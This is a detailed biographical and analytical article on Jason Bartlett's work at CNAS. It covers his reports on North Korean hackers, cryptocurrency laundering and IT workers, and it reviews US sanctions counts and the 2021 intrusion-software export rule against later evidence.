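# Jason Bartlett: career and research on sanctions, North Korean cybercrime and economic security

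## Education, Korean-language training and entry into sanctions research (to 2020)

Jason Bartlett is a Korea specialist who was researching sanctions and North Korean cybercrime at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, by 2020 and stayed until sometime in 2022. His main publications there are three reports on how North Korea steals money online and what the United States and South Korea could do about it. He also led *Sanctions by the Numbers*, a CNAS series that counts US sanctions, and wrote often for The Diplomat, an online magazine about Asia. His degrees are in languages and area studies, and he began researching financial crime after several years of helping North Korean refugees.

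Most public information about Bartlett's early career comes from staff and contributor pages, and the person described usually supplies the text of such pages. The most detailed is his former CNAS staff page, *Jason Bartlett*. The others overlap with it so heavily that their agreement adds little evidence, and the differences are minor. For example, the CNAS page describes him as fluent in Spanish, while The Diplomat's *Jason Bartlett* describes him as "proficient".

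### Languages, refugees and the first research posts

Bartlett took a BS in Spanish language and literature and a BA in international studies at the State University of New York at Oneonta. His intern profile at the Committee for Human Rights in North Korea (HRNK) lists Korean and Spanish as his two language concentrations. It also records a five-month exchange at Hankuk University of Foreign Studies in Seoul, with 200 hours of Korean language, history and politics. During the exchange he visited the Ganghwa Peace Observatory and looked at North Korea through a telescope, which by HRNK's account strengthened his wish to work in international human rights.

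His early internships were with organisations that focus more on North Korea's people than on its weapons. One was at Liberty in North Korea, a non-profit that helps refugees hiding in China to escape and resettle. From winter to spring 2016 he was a research intern at HRNK, a Washington non-governmental organisation that researches and reports on North Korean human rights. HRNK also covers other subjects, and its publications include a 100-page report on the Reconnaissance General Bureau, the intelligence service that runs the country's hackers.

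He also worked directly with North Korean defectors. He spent four years providing linguistic and administrative help to groups that resettle them in South Korea and the United States, according to the author's note in his first report, CNAS's *Exposing the Financial Footprints of North Korea’s Hackers* (2020). Some of that work was translating and interpreting, which he did before graduate school.

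Bartlett earned a master's degree in Asian studies, in the class of 2019, and a graduate certificate in refugee and humanitarian emergencies from Georgetown University's School of Foreign Service. Two federal awards supported his language study in Korea. He held the David L. Boren Fellowship for 2018–2019. The fellowship is part of the National Security Education Program and is funded through the Defense Department. It pays for American graduate students to go abroad and learn languages that few Americans study, in regions that matter to US interests. The other award, the Critical Language Scholarship, is a State Department programme. Syracuse University's *MFA Graduate Student and CLS recipient, Neil Cooney* describes it as eight summer weeks abroad, open to undergraduates and graduate students. CNAS gives no separate year for Bartlett's scholarship.

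Georgetown University's *Three MASIA Students Win the 2018-2019 Boren Graduate Fellowship*, written before he left, describes his plans for the Boren year (MASIA is the university's abbreviation for the master's course). He planned to take the intensive Korean programme at Yonsei University in Seoul and research his thesis at the Asan Institute for Policy Studies, a non-profit research organisation in the same city. The thesis was about the legal and social barriers facing North Korean refugee mothers and their children in South Korea. He also planned to organise language exchanges with refugee students at Seoul's colleges, and he aimed for a career in international human rights law and US government service. His later biographies confirm that he graduated from Yonsei's Korean Language Institute and did research at Asan.

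The plan does not cover banks, hacking or sanctions. But the author's note in his November 2020 CNAS report described his time at Asan and at two Washington organisations as research on "international security threats and illicit activity". He may have done both kinds of work in Seoul, or the emphasis may have changed to suit the audience.

The two Washington organisations were the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and C4ADS, and none of his biographies gives dates for either post. At CSIS, a large think tank, Bartlett worked for the Korea Chair, which researches policy on the Korean peninsula and convenes people from government and business in Washington and Seoul, according to the CSIS recruitment notice *Korea Chair Intern*. C4ADS is a non-profit that investigates security threats from states including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Bartlett's record there is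 easy to confuse with that of Jason Arterburn, one of its North Korea analysts in those years, whose analysis the UN Panel of Experts on North Korea cited (C4ADS, *Jason Arterburn*).

Arterburn's 2018 report for C4ADS, *Dispatched*, may help to explain how someone could move from refugee issues to sanctions research. It covers the workers Pyongyang sends abroad, and its subtitle places their forced labour inside North Korea's "proliferation finance system". Their labour is both a human rights issue and a source of state revenue. Bartlett cited the report in 2020, but it is only a guess that he came to sanctions research this way.

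His translating also fed into his later research. Bartlett volunteered as a news translator at Daily NK, according to *Jason Bartlett*, a speaker biography from ACAMS, an association of anti-money-laundering specialists. Daily NK's *Our History* describes it as a Seoul news organisation, launched in 2004, that covers North Korea through sources inside and outside the country. One of his translations, from May 2020, is Daily NK's *Around 100 top technology university graduates join military*. It reports, citing a single unnamed military source, that North Korea's armed forces had just taken at least 100 of the best graduates from technology universities into their command centres.

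Six months later, Bartlett cited the article in his CNAS report. He qualified the recruitment with "allegedly" but treated it as a sign that cyber capability was becoming a national priority. The article, which doesn't mention hacking or theft, is weak support for that. The recruits were to join the divisions that manage the military's internal network, and the source linked them to the development of long-range and submarine-launched missiles.

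His background was more useful elsewhere in the report, where he drew on Korean-language reporting from Voice of America and printed names in Korean script, which lets readers look them up in Korean sources. He also urged the State Department to work with defector-led groups, and with defectors who had worked for the Reconnaissance General Bureau, to find North Korean hackers abroad.

### The programme at CNAS

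By 18 November 2020, when that report came out, Bartlett was a research assistant in CNAS's Energy, Economics, and Security Program. According to CNAS's *Energy, Economics & Security*, the programme studies how changes in the global marketplace affect US security and foreign policy, and it develops strategies for using economic and financial power.

Its director at the time, Elizabeth Rosenberg, had advised senior Treasury officials from 2009 to 2013, when she worked on tightening sanctions against Iran and on new ones against Libya and Syria. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Elizabeth Rosenberg*, she ran the CNAS programme from September 2013 until January 2021 and then returned to the department. Bartlett thanks her in his first report for help with its production. On 22 June, CNAS (2021) named Emily Kilcrease as the new director. Kilcrease came from the Office of the U.S. Trade Representative,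 where she had worked on export controls and on the committee that screens foreign investment in American companies. In August, CNAS (2021) announced three new adjunct fellows for the programme, including Go Myong-Hyun of the Asan Institute, and Kilcrease called economic statecraft and sanctions "core pillars" of the programme's research.

A research assistant's job at CNAS is junior and involves a lot of administration. CNAS's *Research Assistant/Research Associate, Energy, Economics, and Security Program*, an undated advertisement that is probably later than Bartlett's time, lists literature reviews, draft sections of reports, editing and short articles for outside publications, as well as grant reports, event logistics and expense claims. An associate, the rank Bartlett later reached, has the same basic duties but works with more autonomy and needs several years' experience. US–China economics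 is the advertisement's first priority and Mandarin is the preferred foreign language, but employees can also do research that suits their own skills. Bartlett evidently had that freedom, since he was the sole author of his first report, which is more than the advertisement requires of an assistant.

### Sanctions, export controls and money outside the banks

A sanction is a legal restriction, usually financial, that a government places on foreign people, companies or states to punish or change their conduct. In the United States, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers financial sanctions. Its basic act is designation, which means adding a person or entity to a sanctions list.

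A designation is usually based on an executive order in which the president describes a type of target. For example, Executive Order 13687 covers North Korea's government and those who support it, and Executive Order 13694 covers serious malicious hacking from abroad. OFAC gathers evidence that a particular person or company fits the description. It doesn't warn the target, because that would give the target time to move its money. It then publishes the name on the Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) List. From then on, anyone in the United States who holds the target's property must freeze it, and Americans may not deal with the target without a license from OFAC.

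Freezing money does not transfer ownership of it. To take it permanently, the government has to go to court, as the Justice Department did in August 2020 when it sought forfeiture of 280 cryptocurrency accounts it tied to North Korean hacks. A target can petition for delisting by showing that OFAC had its facts wrong or that the conduct has stopped.

The SDN List works mostly on the people and firms around a North Korean hacker, since a hacker in Pyongyang has no account in New York to freeze. Foreign banks usually settle dollar payments through accounts at American banks and risk losing that access if they handle a listed customer's money, so they check their customers against the list too. Entries can be as specific as a single cryptocurrency wallet. VOA Korean's *U.S. Actively Tracks North Korea's Illegal Cyber Activities* (2022) reported in an interview with Bartlett that by May 2022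 the US government had added four wallets linked to the Lazarus Group, the name given to North Korean state hackers blamed for major thefts.

Export controls require a licence to send certain goods, software and technology to certain countries or buyers. The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign parties to which exports need a licence. Suppose an invented company, Blue Heron Trading, buys American computer chips and keeps dollars at a New York bank. If OFAC puts Blue Heron on the SDN List, the bank freezes the account, and no American may sell it chips or buy anything from it. If the Commerce Department puts it on the Entity List instead, the chip maker needs a licence for the shipment and may well be refused, but the bank account stays open and Americans can still buy Blue Heron's products.

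When enough of a country's banks and trading companies are under sanctions, ordinary trade becomes very hard because even willing buyers have trouble paying. North Korea's older method of evading sanctions was smuggling. Ioanes (2021), who interviewed Bartlett for Business Insider, describes secret ship-to-ship transfers of coal, chemicals and luxury goods. Cryptocurrency offers another method because holders can send it directly to others without going through a bank that enforces sanctions. The Belfer Center's *North Korean Cryptocurrency Operations* cites a UN estimate that North Korea stole about $316.4 million in virtual assets between January 2019 and November 2020. Bartlett's CNAS report says most governments have far less regulatory power over such assets than over ordinary money. According to Bartlett, stealing them is cheap and carries little risk, but moving the proceeds takes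 launderers and support networks abroad.

It is harder to say how much of this is due to sanctions. In an article for The Sejong Institute (2022), Bartlett noted that US sanctions on North Korea grew sharply in 2016, the year Bitcoin gained mass popularity, and thought the timing of Pyongyang's turn to cryptocurrency was "likely not just a coincidence". The timing cannot show which cause mattered more, because Bitcoin's rise would have attracted thieves even from a country under no sanctions. North Korea's hackers also kept targeting banks. In 2016, $81 million was stolen from Bangladesh's central bank, a theft that the US government attributed to the Lazarus Group.

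Bartlett usually calls this proliferation finance, a term that normally means raising or moving money for nuclear, chemical, biological or missile programmes. In the 2020 report he used it for all state-sponsored activity that procures illicit funds for North Korea's government. This broader definition is defensible because stolen money spent on other things frees money for missiles, and outsiders cannot see the budget. But a total based on it would not measure weapons spending, because it would include money a North Korean programmer earned for the regime through freelance jobs on Upwork, however that money was spent.

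## The first CNAS report: how North Korean hacking pays for weapons (November 2020)

*Exposing the Financial Footprints of North Korea's Hackers* is a CNAS policy brief for US officials and banks. Bartlett argues that as sanctions cut North Korea's ordinary trade, the government makes up the loss by stealing online. Online theft is cheap and low-risk, but the hackers still need launderers, front companies and internet connections in other countries, and Bartlett thinks many of the hackers also train abroad. He concludes that the United States should pressure their foreign helpers and try to stop North Korea from training hackers abroad.

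The claim that hacking makes up for lost trade has the least support. Bartlett's footnote for it cites a general State Department page on North Korea sanctions, and he gives no trade figures to compare with the thefts. To show the scale, he cites a 2019 UN estimate that North Korean hackers had tried to steal $2 billion for the country's weapons programmes. They stole about that much in 2025 alone, according to figures from the security firm CrowdStrike reported in Fortune (2026). Bartlett doesn't trace any stolen money to a particular weapons purchase.

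The most detailed check on his claims is the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025). Eleven governments, including those of the United States, South Korea and Japan, run the team, which took up the work of the disbanded UN Panel of Experts. The report came closer to showing a link to weapons. Ryugyong Technology Company, which belongs to North Korea's Munitions Industry Department, employed IT workers in China and also tried to buy drone parts there. The team judged that the workers' earnings "likely partially funded" these efforts. It also found that the agencies behind such companies spend some of their income on domestic building projects and consumer goods. Much of the report's evidence is unpublished information that outsiders can't fully check, and it comes from the eleven governments, which all want the sanctions enforced.

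Bartlett used public sources. The report's 43 footnotes mostly cite UN Panel of Experts reports, US criminal cases and sanctions notices, and the press, including some Korean-language reporting. He cites no interviews of his own. The defector testimony comes second-hand from Business Insider, the New York Times and C4ADS, and he cites a tweet for one claim about attacks on Covid vaccine companies. Neil Bhatiya, Andrea Mihailescu and Aaron Arnold peer-reviewed the report, and Maura McCarthy also reviewed it.

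### The hacking units

Bartlett describes Bureau 121 as the main unit for cyber operations, including financial crime, in the Reconnaissance General Bureau, an intelligence service. He estimates that the Reconnaissance General Bureau has 6,000 cyber agents in four subgroups, but gives no footnote for the number. He also writes, citing a US Army manual, that Mirim College trains about 100 new hackers a year.

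The best-known subgroup is the Lazarus Group, which the US government blames for the $81 million Bangladesh theft, the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures and the 2017 WannaCry attack. In Bangladesh, the hackers attacked the central bank's connection to SWIFT, the messaging network banks use to order transfers. WannaCry was ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. It spread through a weakness in Microsoft Windows to more than 300,000 computers in 150 countries, and Bartlett blames organisations that had not updated their systems.

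He doesn't say how much WannaCry earned, so readers learn more from the case about the hackers' reach than about their income. He also suggests that Mirim College's emphasis on Windows "could possibly explain" the attack. That is weak evidence, since most office computers run Windows and any hacker would have reason to study it.

Investigators have since redrawn much of the organisation:

| Group | Bartlett for CNAS, 2020 | Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, 2025 |
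|---|---|---|
| Lazarus Group | Disrupts or destroys enemy networks; includes Andariel and Bluenoroff | Four groups under the Reconnaissance General Bureau's 110 Research Institute; Andariel is not one of them |
| Bluenoroff and APT38 | Two groups, one for financial cybercrime and one that mainly attacks banks | Two older names for activity by the groups now called TraderTraitor and CryptoCore |
| Andariel | Scouts enemy networks for weaknesses | Part of Office 970; steals military technology and uses ransomware to pay its own costs |
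| APT37 | Suspected spying group, possibly connected to Lazarus | Part of the Ministry of State Security, a separate agency; spies on defectors and South Korea's government |

The names are confusing because security researchers first group hackers by their tools and targets, and it may take years to match a group to a North Korean office. Bartlett followed the Treasury, which had sanctioned Andariel and Bluenoroff as parts of Lazarus in 2019. More importantly, he left out Kimsuky, a group that spies on officials, journalists and foreign policy researchers.

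### Launderers and IT workers abroad

Bartlett's best evidence of foreign help is a US criminal case. In March 2020 the Justice Department charged two Chinese nationals with laundering over $100 million in stolen cryptocurrency for people in North Korea. A forfeiture complaint alleged that the scheme was connected to the Lazarus Group's theft of nearly $250 million. He also describes Glocom, a technology company in Malaysia that UN investigators identified as a front for the Reconnaissance General Bureau.

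Later evidence strongly supports him on this. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team found that North Korea still relies heavily on Chinese brokers to turn stolen cryptocurrency into cash and has laundered money through at least 15 Chinese banks. Between 2020 and 2022, two employees of a company in Shenzhen helped North Korean hackers plan thefts. But the network extends well beyond the three countries Bartlett concentrated on, with brokers in Cambodia and the United Arab Emirates, a forger in Pakistan and a woman in Argentina who managed more than 20 payment accounts for two IT workers.

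Bartlett accused regulators in China, Russia and India of "willful blindness" to sanctions violations. There is now better evidence of this in China than he had. Governments on the monitoring team gave Beijing names, photographs and bank details of suspected launderers, and China gave no sign that it had acted, though it did send home many groups of North Korean workers in 2024. China says it upholds UN sanctions on North Korea, but the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Facilitation of Sanctions and Export Control Evasion* (2025) calls China the sanctions' "primary point of failure". When the research firm Strider accused Chinese front companies of helping North Korean IT workers, a Chinese embassy spokesman told Fortune (2025) that he didn't know the details but that China opposed "false allegations and smears".

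Bartlett is more careful about Russia at first. In the CNAS report, he cites a security firm's evidence of possible links between North Korean hackers and TrickBot, a malicious program with Russian-speaking operators, but says this does not suggest direct involvement by the Russian state. Yet one of his recommendations is to "further expose" Chinese and Russian exchanges of intelligence and malware with North Korean agents, as if he had already established them. The monitoring team's later cases fit his more cautious claim. In 2025, for example, a North Korean group rented ransomware from Qilin, a Russia-based gang that the team considers criminal rather than state-sponsored.

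He also distinguished the hackers from North Korea's overseas IT workers, who take programming jobs, often through freelance websites, and send much of their pay to the government. A UN resolution required countries to send North Korean workers home by December 2019, but UN investigators found three groups of IT workers still in Vladivostok, earning about $230,000 in March 2020. Bartlett thought the IT workers' methods were much less sophisticated than the hackers', but warned that even "modest amounts of money" could help the weapons programme.

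North Korean IT workers' earnings are no longer modest. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team estimates that they earned $350–800 million in 2024, roughly 30% to 67% of the $1.19 billion in cryptocurrency that it says hackers stole that year. It estimates that 1,000 to 1,500 of the workers are in China and 150 to 300 are in Russia, with much smaller numbers in six other countries. Bartlett had listed India, Belarus and Malaysia as places where North Korean cyber agents reportedly operated, but none of them is among the team's eight countries. The team's list covers 2024 and 2025 and leaves out hackers who are not IT workers, so it doesn't show that he was wrong in 2020.

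Another 450 to 1,200 IT workers work from inside North Korea, so sending workers home no longer ends the income. Chinese and Russian companies have helped by improving the country's internet service. Bartlett named two of them, China Unicom and TransTeleCom, in 2020.

Some people do both IT work and hacking. Bartlett's example was Park Jin Hyok, whom US prosecutors charged in 2018 over the Sony, Bangladesh and WannaCry attacks. Park did legitimate programming in China for a front company while allegedly hacking for the Reconnaissance General Bureau. Bartlett warned that Park was not typical of IT workers, but he wanted investigators to look for similar cases.

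A theft in March 2024 supports Bartlett's view that moving stolen money can be harder than stealing it. A developer on the online game Munchables, probably a North Korean IT worker, exploited the game's code and took cryptocurrency worth $62.5 million. To cash it out, the thieves first had to move about 17,400 ether off the blockchain the game used. The fast services moved at most 3 ether at a time, and the slow one took 14 days. The thieves returned the money the next day.

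It also supports his distinction between hackers and IT workers. *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025), from the North Korea analysis website 38 North, notes that the thieves knew how to write software but not how to launder money. It criticises the monitoring team for treating IT workers as an extension of the hacking programme, because this can obscure the extent to which they are a separate business.

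### Foreign universities

The CNAS report's discussion of students is mostly inference. Bartlett shows that North Koreans study technical subjects abroad. China had 1,878 North Korean students in 2016, and in 2013 the Harbin Institute of Technology announced the arrival of nine students from Kim Chaek University of Technology, where Park had studied. In 2019, China and North Korea signed an agreement to expand academic exchanges.

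Bartlett has some evidence that hackers have trained in China. Kim Heung-kwang, a defector who used to teach computer science in North Korea, said he had taught some of the country's first hackers before they went to China for more training. Bartlett also cites a 2016 Voice of America report, in Korean, that North Korea was sending 50 to 60 gifted science students abroad to become cyber agents. But he doesn't identify anyone who went from a Chinese university to a hacking unit, and he usually says that universities "could" provide the skills.

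The evidence on India is weaker still. It concerns a space science centre that had taught 32 North Koreans by 2015, including Paek Chang Ho, whom the UN later sanctioned for his part in a 2012 rocket launch. UN investigators were worried about missiles. Bartlett adds that the courses gave students access to technology that would also be useful for cybercrime, but he gives no evidence that anyone used it that way. His source on Paek is a newspaper article whose headline reports India's denial that it trained North Koreans in ballistic technology, but he doesn't mention the denial. His summary still lists India with China and Russia as a place from which North Korea conducts cybercrime.

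The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team found other sources of training. Moranbong University, a North Korean institution, supplies graduates to the Reconnaissance General Bureau's hacking units, and in Laos experienced IT workers train new arrivals on the job. In 2024 a Russian educational organisation sponsored student visas as cover for hundreds of North Koreans who came to work, some of them in IT. Bartlett had warned that workers and hackers might get around the sanctions by posing as students.

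### The six recommendations

Bartlett addressed his proposals to three government departments and to the banks:

1. OFAC would set up an exchange on North Korean cybercrime, with regular briefings on warning signs for banks and law enforcement. His model was a similar exchange run by the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network.
2. The Justice Department would fine US financial institutions that had not adopted basic cybersecurity measures by the end of 2021. It could also demand security audits in deferred prosecution agreements, under which prosecutors suspend a case while a company meets their conditions.
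3. US banks would ask the foreign banks they deal with about cybersecurity, refuse transactions from those with poor protection and report suspicious activity to the Treasury.
4. The State Department would track North Koreans taking computing degrees in China, India, Russia, Belarus and Malaysia. A task force would review the courses and publish the names of suspect institutions and people.
5. The State Department would work with intelligence agencies, think tanks and defectors to research foreign help for the hackers and the illegal employment of IT workers.
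6. The Treasury would sanction foreign institutions that train North Korean hackers, share technology with them or ignore what they are doing.

The information exchange is the most practical of these, since it needs little more than staff and willing banks. It is harder to see how the fines would work, because Bartlett doesn't name a law that would let the Justice Department punish a bank just for poor security. The last proposal is the most demanding and has the least evidence to support it. He writes that universities may train hackers "wittingly or unwittingly", so a university could face sanctions because of what a former student might do later.

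US policy has since moved toward the sixth recommendation, but the sanctions have mostly targeted suppliers, launderers and people involved in the IT worker schemes. In January 2025 OFAC sanctioned a Chinese company for supplying laptops and other equipment for the IT worker scheme, Fortune reported. In August it sanctioned more participants under Executive Order 13687, one of the two orders Bartlett had suggested using, according to the law firm Akin Gump (2025). In November it sanctioned eight people, six of them in China and Russia, for handling money from hackers and IT workers, according to *North Korea’s Cybercrime Threat Is Growing in Both Size and Sophistication* (2025), from the think tank FDD. The Treasury had already sanctioned Lazarus Group launderers eight months before Bartlett's report came out, so these actions don't show that officials were following his advice.

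The main international partner in Bartlett's research proposals was the UN Panel of Experts, whose renewal Russia vetoed in 2024. Bartlett had wanted the panel to include a section on cyber-enabled proliferation finance in its reports. The monitoring team that replaced it has published a full report on hacking and IT workers, with help from private security companies, and a State Department official briefed UN members on it, according to VOA's *Protecting the US from DPRK Cyber Crimes*. The team also recommends stronger cybersecurity requirements for financial institutions, much as Bartlett did in 2020. It is unclear whether OFAC set up the exchange he proposed.

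Sanctions on helpers may also achieve less than he hoped. By November 2025, the SDN List had 101 entries with addresses in China or Hong Kong under North Korea programmes, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Sunha Bae, in CSIS's *Hidden Enablers*, finds that US sanctions on Chinese, Russian and Cambodian helpers have had limited results and that the number of IT workers abroad has not fallen much. Bae wants more countries to enforce cryptocurrency rules and Southeast Asian governments to get more help detecting hackers who use their networks. In his February 2022 report, CNAS (2022), Bartlett again asked the Treasury to sanction anyone who helps North Korean cybercrime. This time he singled out cryptocurrency brokers and telecommunications companies, for which the evidence is much better than it is for universities.

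## Sanctions data, China and export controls (December 2020 to January 2022)

In his first report, Bartlett asked the Treasury to sanction more people. He later led CNAS's *Sanctions by the Numbers*, a series of short articles and charts that break down US designations and delistings by year, country and programme (the law or executive order behind each designation). CNAS staff compile the figures from public government records, mostly OFAC's. The series became a monthly newsletter in April 2021, and CNAS (2021) said that The Wall Street Journal, Reuters and Axios used it in their reporting.

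Johnpatrick Imperiale wrote the first edition of the series in February 2020. Abigail Eineman wrote the next two, on the geographic distribution of sanctions and on Iran, and Francis Shin wrote the fourth, on China. Shin and Sam Dorshimer then wrote CNAS's review of 2020. Bartlett led the series while still a research assistant, according to his author biography in The Diplomat, and CNAS (2022) still described him as its leader in June 2022.

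He wrote CNAS's review of 2021 with Euihyun Bae. He probably also co-wrote the May 2021 edition on cyber sanctions, but the evidence is thin. Woodard's student paper, *Policy Analysis Paper 1* (2023), credits it to "Bartlett & Ophel". It is unclear whether he wrote that summer's editions on Venezuela and on secondary sanctions.

### Counting the sanctions of 2021

The 2021 review, published in January 2022, counts 765 designations and 787 delistings. OFAC often sanctions someone under more than one programme, so the authors needed a rule for overlaps. Suppose it lists a Burmese general under both the Burma programme and the Global Magnitsky programme, which covers human rights abuses and corruption anywhere in the world. The general adds one to the total of 765, but also adds one to the Burma figure and one to the Global Magnitsky figure. (The review's own example has a slip in it. A person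 sanctioned under these two programmes somehow ends up in the count for cyber sanctions.)

The programme figures can therefore add up to more than 765. The review lists nine thematic programmes, which target a type of conduct rather than a country:

| Thematic programme | Designations in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Human rights and corruption (Global Magnitsky) | 173 |
| Global terrorism | 90 |
| Cyber (CYBER2) | 39 |
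| Drug kingpins | 36 |
| Election interference | 33 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 23 |
| Global drug trade | 8 |
| Transnational crime | 6 |
| Foreign terrorist organisations | 3 |

These sum to 411, which is 54% of 765, but the review gives 49% of designations as thematic and 51% as country-specific. Those percentages make sense if they are shares of all the programme entries (about 840) rather than of the 765 designations. Some people probably appear twice even within the 411, because the Treasury often sanctioned Russians under both the cyber and election programmes. The review's claim that most designations were country-specific is therefore less certain than it appears.

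The review also gives its total, 765, as the figure for both 2021 and President Biden's first year, but Donald Trump was president until 20 January 2021. His administration sanctioned people that month, including the owner of a pizzeria in Verona whom it had mistaken for someone else.

Also, 70 of the 765 are Chinese companies on a Treasury list that is separate from the SDN List and carries lighter restrictions. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OFAC Year in Review 2021* credits CNAS for the figure of 765 but wrongly describes all of them as "full blocking sanctions".

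CNAS's review of 2022 gives a different number for 2021, 743 people and organisations added to the SDN List, and doesn't explain the difference. CNAS had stopped counting ships and aircraft by then, which would lower the total, but excluding the 70 Chinese companies alone would lower it to 695, below 743. For 2022, CNAS gives 2,275 additions, while Morrison Foerster's *OFAC Year in Review 2022* gives 2,549. These differences don't change the finding that sanctions roughly tripled after Russia invaded Ukraine, but they matter when comparing years as close as 2019 (785 designations), 2020 (777) and 2021.

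Bartlett and Bae's interpretation of the delistings is less convincing. About 83% involved drug trafficking programmes, which they suggest may mean the sanctions worked by changing the targets' behaviour. OFAC does remove names for that reason, but Morrison Foerster thought the removals were probably routine maintenance and a result of the new administration's review of sanctions. The count doesn't distinguish between traffickers who reformed and old entries that OFAC was clearing out.

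The review also contrasts Trump's preference for acting alone with Biden's work with allies. It gives good examples, such as the sanctions on Belarus that the United States coordinated with the European Union, Britain and Canada. CSIS's *The Coordination Gap* measured coordination with allies over a much longer period and found that US designations had grown roughly 13-fold in two decades, while the share that the EU and Britain matched had stayed about the same.

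### Cyber sanctions

CNAS's May 2021 edition on cyber sanctions is the closest to Bartlett's own research. It counts 311 cyber-related designations up to April 2021, of which 141 were in Russia, 112 in Iran and 18 in North Korea. Most of the other 40 were people and companies elsewhere who had worked with sanctioned targets from those three countries.

The "cyber-related" category is broad enough to include two Russian companies that supplied diving equipment to the FSB, Russia's internal security agency, allegedly to help it monitor undersea communications cables. Outside the main cyber programme, CNAS counted only the designations that Treasury press releases linked to cyber activity, so the total depends partly on how officials described them.

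The edition argues that cyber sanctions tend to come late because attacks are hard to attribute to a particular person or organisation. Hackers often work from Russia or China, where US investigators have little reach, or from places that enforce sanctions poorly. President Obama created the first sanctions programme for hacking in 2015, after the attack on Sony Pictures, but the Treasury didn't use it until he amended it the following year. In September 2018, nearly four years after the Sony attack, the Treasury sanctioned Park Jin Hyok for his part in it. It sanctioned the Lazarus Group in 2019.

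The Treasury can partly get around this by using its country programmes. To sanction a North Korean under one of these, it only has to link the person to a government body already under sanctions, which is easier than proving who carried out a hack. The Treasury made all 18 North Korean designations this way, and it used the main cyber programme for only 19% of the Iranian ones.

By May 2021 the Justice Department had indicted more than 25 Chinese nationals for hacking and related offences, including army officers it blamed for stealing data from the credit agency Equifax. But the Treasury had not sanctioned anyone for hacking on behalf of the Chinese government. All five of its cyber designations in China were for helping Russians or North Koreans. Difficulty with attribution doesn't explain why there were so few sanctions on China, since the Justice Department evidently thought it knew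 who the hackers were. CNAS gives partly diplomatic reasons: Washington wanted to avoid escalation, and the two governments had agreed to treat commercial spying differently from spying for national security.

CNAS concedes that sanctions may do little material damage to hackers, but argues that they are useful for "naming and shaming", since each announcement publicises links between hackers and governments and helps allies share information. For example, when the Treasury sanctioned Maksim Yakubets, the leader of a Russian gang that stole banking passwords, it also accused him of working for the FSB.

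That information is useful to banks and investigators, but whether the shaming works is less clear. The edition gives no example of a government restraining its hackers after such an announcement, and it reports that serious attacks continued while annual cyber designations rose from 15 in 2012 to 90 in 2020. Indictments also name hackers publicly, so publicity alone is a weak reason to use sanctions.

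CNAS warned in its first edition that the number of designations cannot exactly measure the pressure on a target or whether sanctions are effective. A single designation can matter more than dozens of others. The United States sanctioned Venezuela's state oil company in 2019, and the country's oil export revenue fell from $4.8 billion in 2018 to $477 million in 2020, although production was already falling before the main sanctions began.

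A low count can even be a sign of success. Under secondary sanctions, foreign companies can lose access to the US market for doing business with a sanctioned target, even when the transaction has no connection to the United States. CNAS's August 2021 edition on secondary sanctions found that Washington had rarely needed to impose them on European companies, because almost all of them obeyed.

### China and the intrusion-software rule

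Bartlett wrote little about China and technology controls in this period. The Diplomat published twelve of his articles between mid-August and mid-November 2021, and only one was about export controls. His other main writing on the subject is a short passage in the 2021 review.

That passage covers the 70 Chinese companies on the separate Treasury list. In June 2021 Biden issued an order replacing a Trump-era ban on investing in companies with ties to China's military. The order moved responsibility for the list from the Defense Department to the Treasury and extended it to companies whose surveillance technology helps governments repress people. Bartlett and Bae point out that most of the 70 were carried over from the Defense Department's list. Most of China's 2021 figure, the third-highest of any country programme, therefore did not represent new pressure.

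*New Rule From US Commerce May Help Limit Spread of North Korean Cybercrime* came out on 21 October 2021, the day the Commerce Department published a rule controlling exports of hacking tools. The United States had agreed to such controls in 2013 in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls. Commerce proposed a version in 2015 and received almost 300 comments, many warning that it would obstruct legitimate security research. The government then negotiated narrower terms with the other members.

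According to the official text, the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021), the rule covers systems that generate, deliver or control intrusion software, the technology for developing such software, and equipment for monitoring internet traffic. Exporters can send these to most countries without a licence, but there are several restrictions:

- The exemption never applies to the most restricted countries, which the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) lists as Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria.
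- Sales to government buyers in a longer list of countries, including China and Russia, need a licence, with a few exceptions for Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan.
- Sales to private buyers in China, Russia and some other countries also need one, unless the buyer belongs to a favoured category or the export is for reporting a security flaw or responding to an attack.
- Exporters lose the exemption anywhere if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the product to break into a system without the owner's permission.

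Bartlett wrote that the rule covered any intrusion software sold to any Chinese or Russian person, "including defensive products". It did cover sales to private buyers, but he left out the exceptions for defensive work. CyberScoop's *Commerce Department rule to limit sale of offensive cyber tools to China* reported that defensive software was largely exempt.

Bartlett argued that American and European companies might be supplying North Korea by accident. They could sell a hacking tool to a buyer in China or Russia, who could then pass it on to North Korean hackers or use it to help them. This is plausible, given how much help the hackers get in China. But Bartlett doesn't cite a case in which they obtained a commercial hacking tool this way, and email phishing, which he lists among their methods, doesn't require one. The rule also doesn't cover software that is already publicly available.

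The affected trade may also be small. When Commerce issued the final version, it reported in the Federal Register (2022) that exporters had made 980 shipments in 2020 in the product categories that already existed. Only 120 of these, worth about $1.9 million, went to the group of countries where private buyers face restrictions. Commerce had no direct figures for the new categories. Bartlett wrote that the rule would "likely impact" the Lazarus Group's operations, a stronger claim than his evidence supports. His more cautious claim, that it "may help" to disrupt coordination among the criminals who aid North Korean hackers, seems about right.

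CNAS's edition on secondary sanctions describes new Chinese rules meant to protect companies from foreign laws that reach into China, including US sanctions. CNAS thought such rules could weaken secondary sanctions somewhat, but that the sanctions would remain powerful as long as companies needed the US economy and financial system. Bartlett doesn't appear to have published anything under his own name about China's countermeasures against sanctions.

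### The side effects of sanctions

In December 2020, a month after his first report, Bartlett and Emily Jin published *How US Sanctions Are Pushing Iran, Venezuela, and North Korea Closer Together* in The Diplomat. Countries that can't trade normally have good reason to trade with each other, and they have less to lose by breaking US rules. More sanctions could therefore strengthen these ties. Bartlett and Jin wanted Washington to undercut this coalition by adapting how it implements sanctions.

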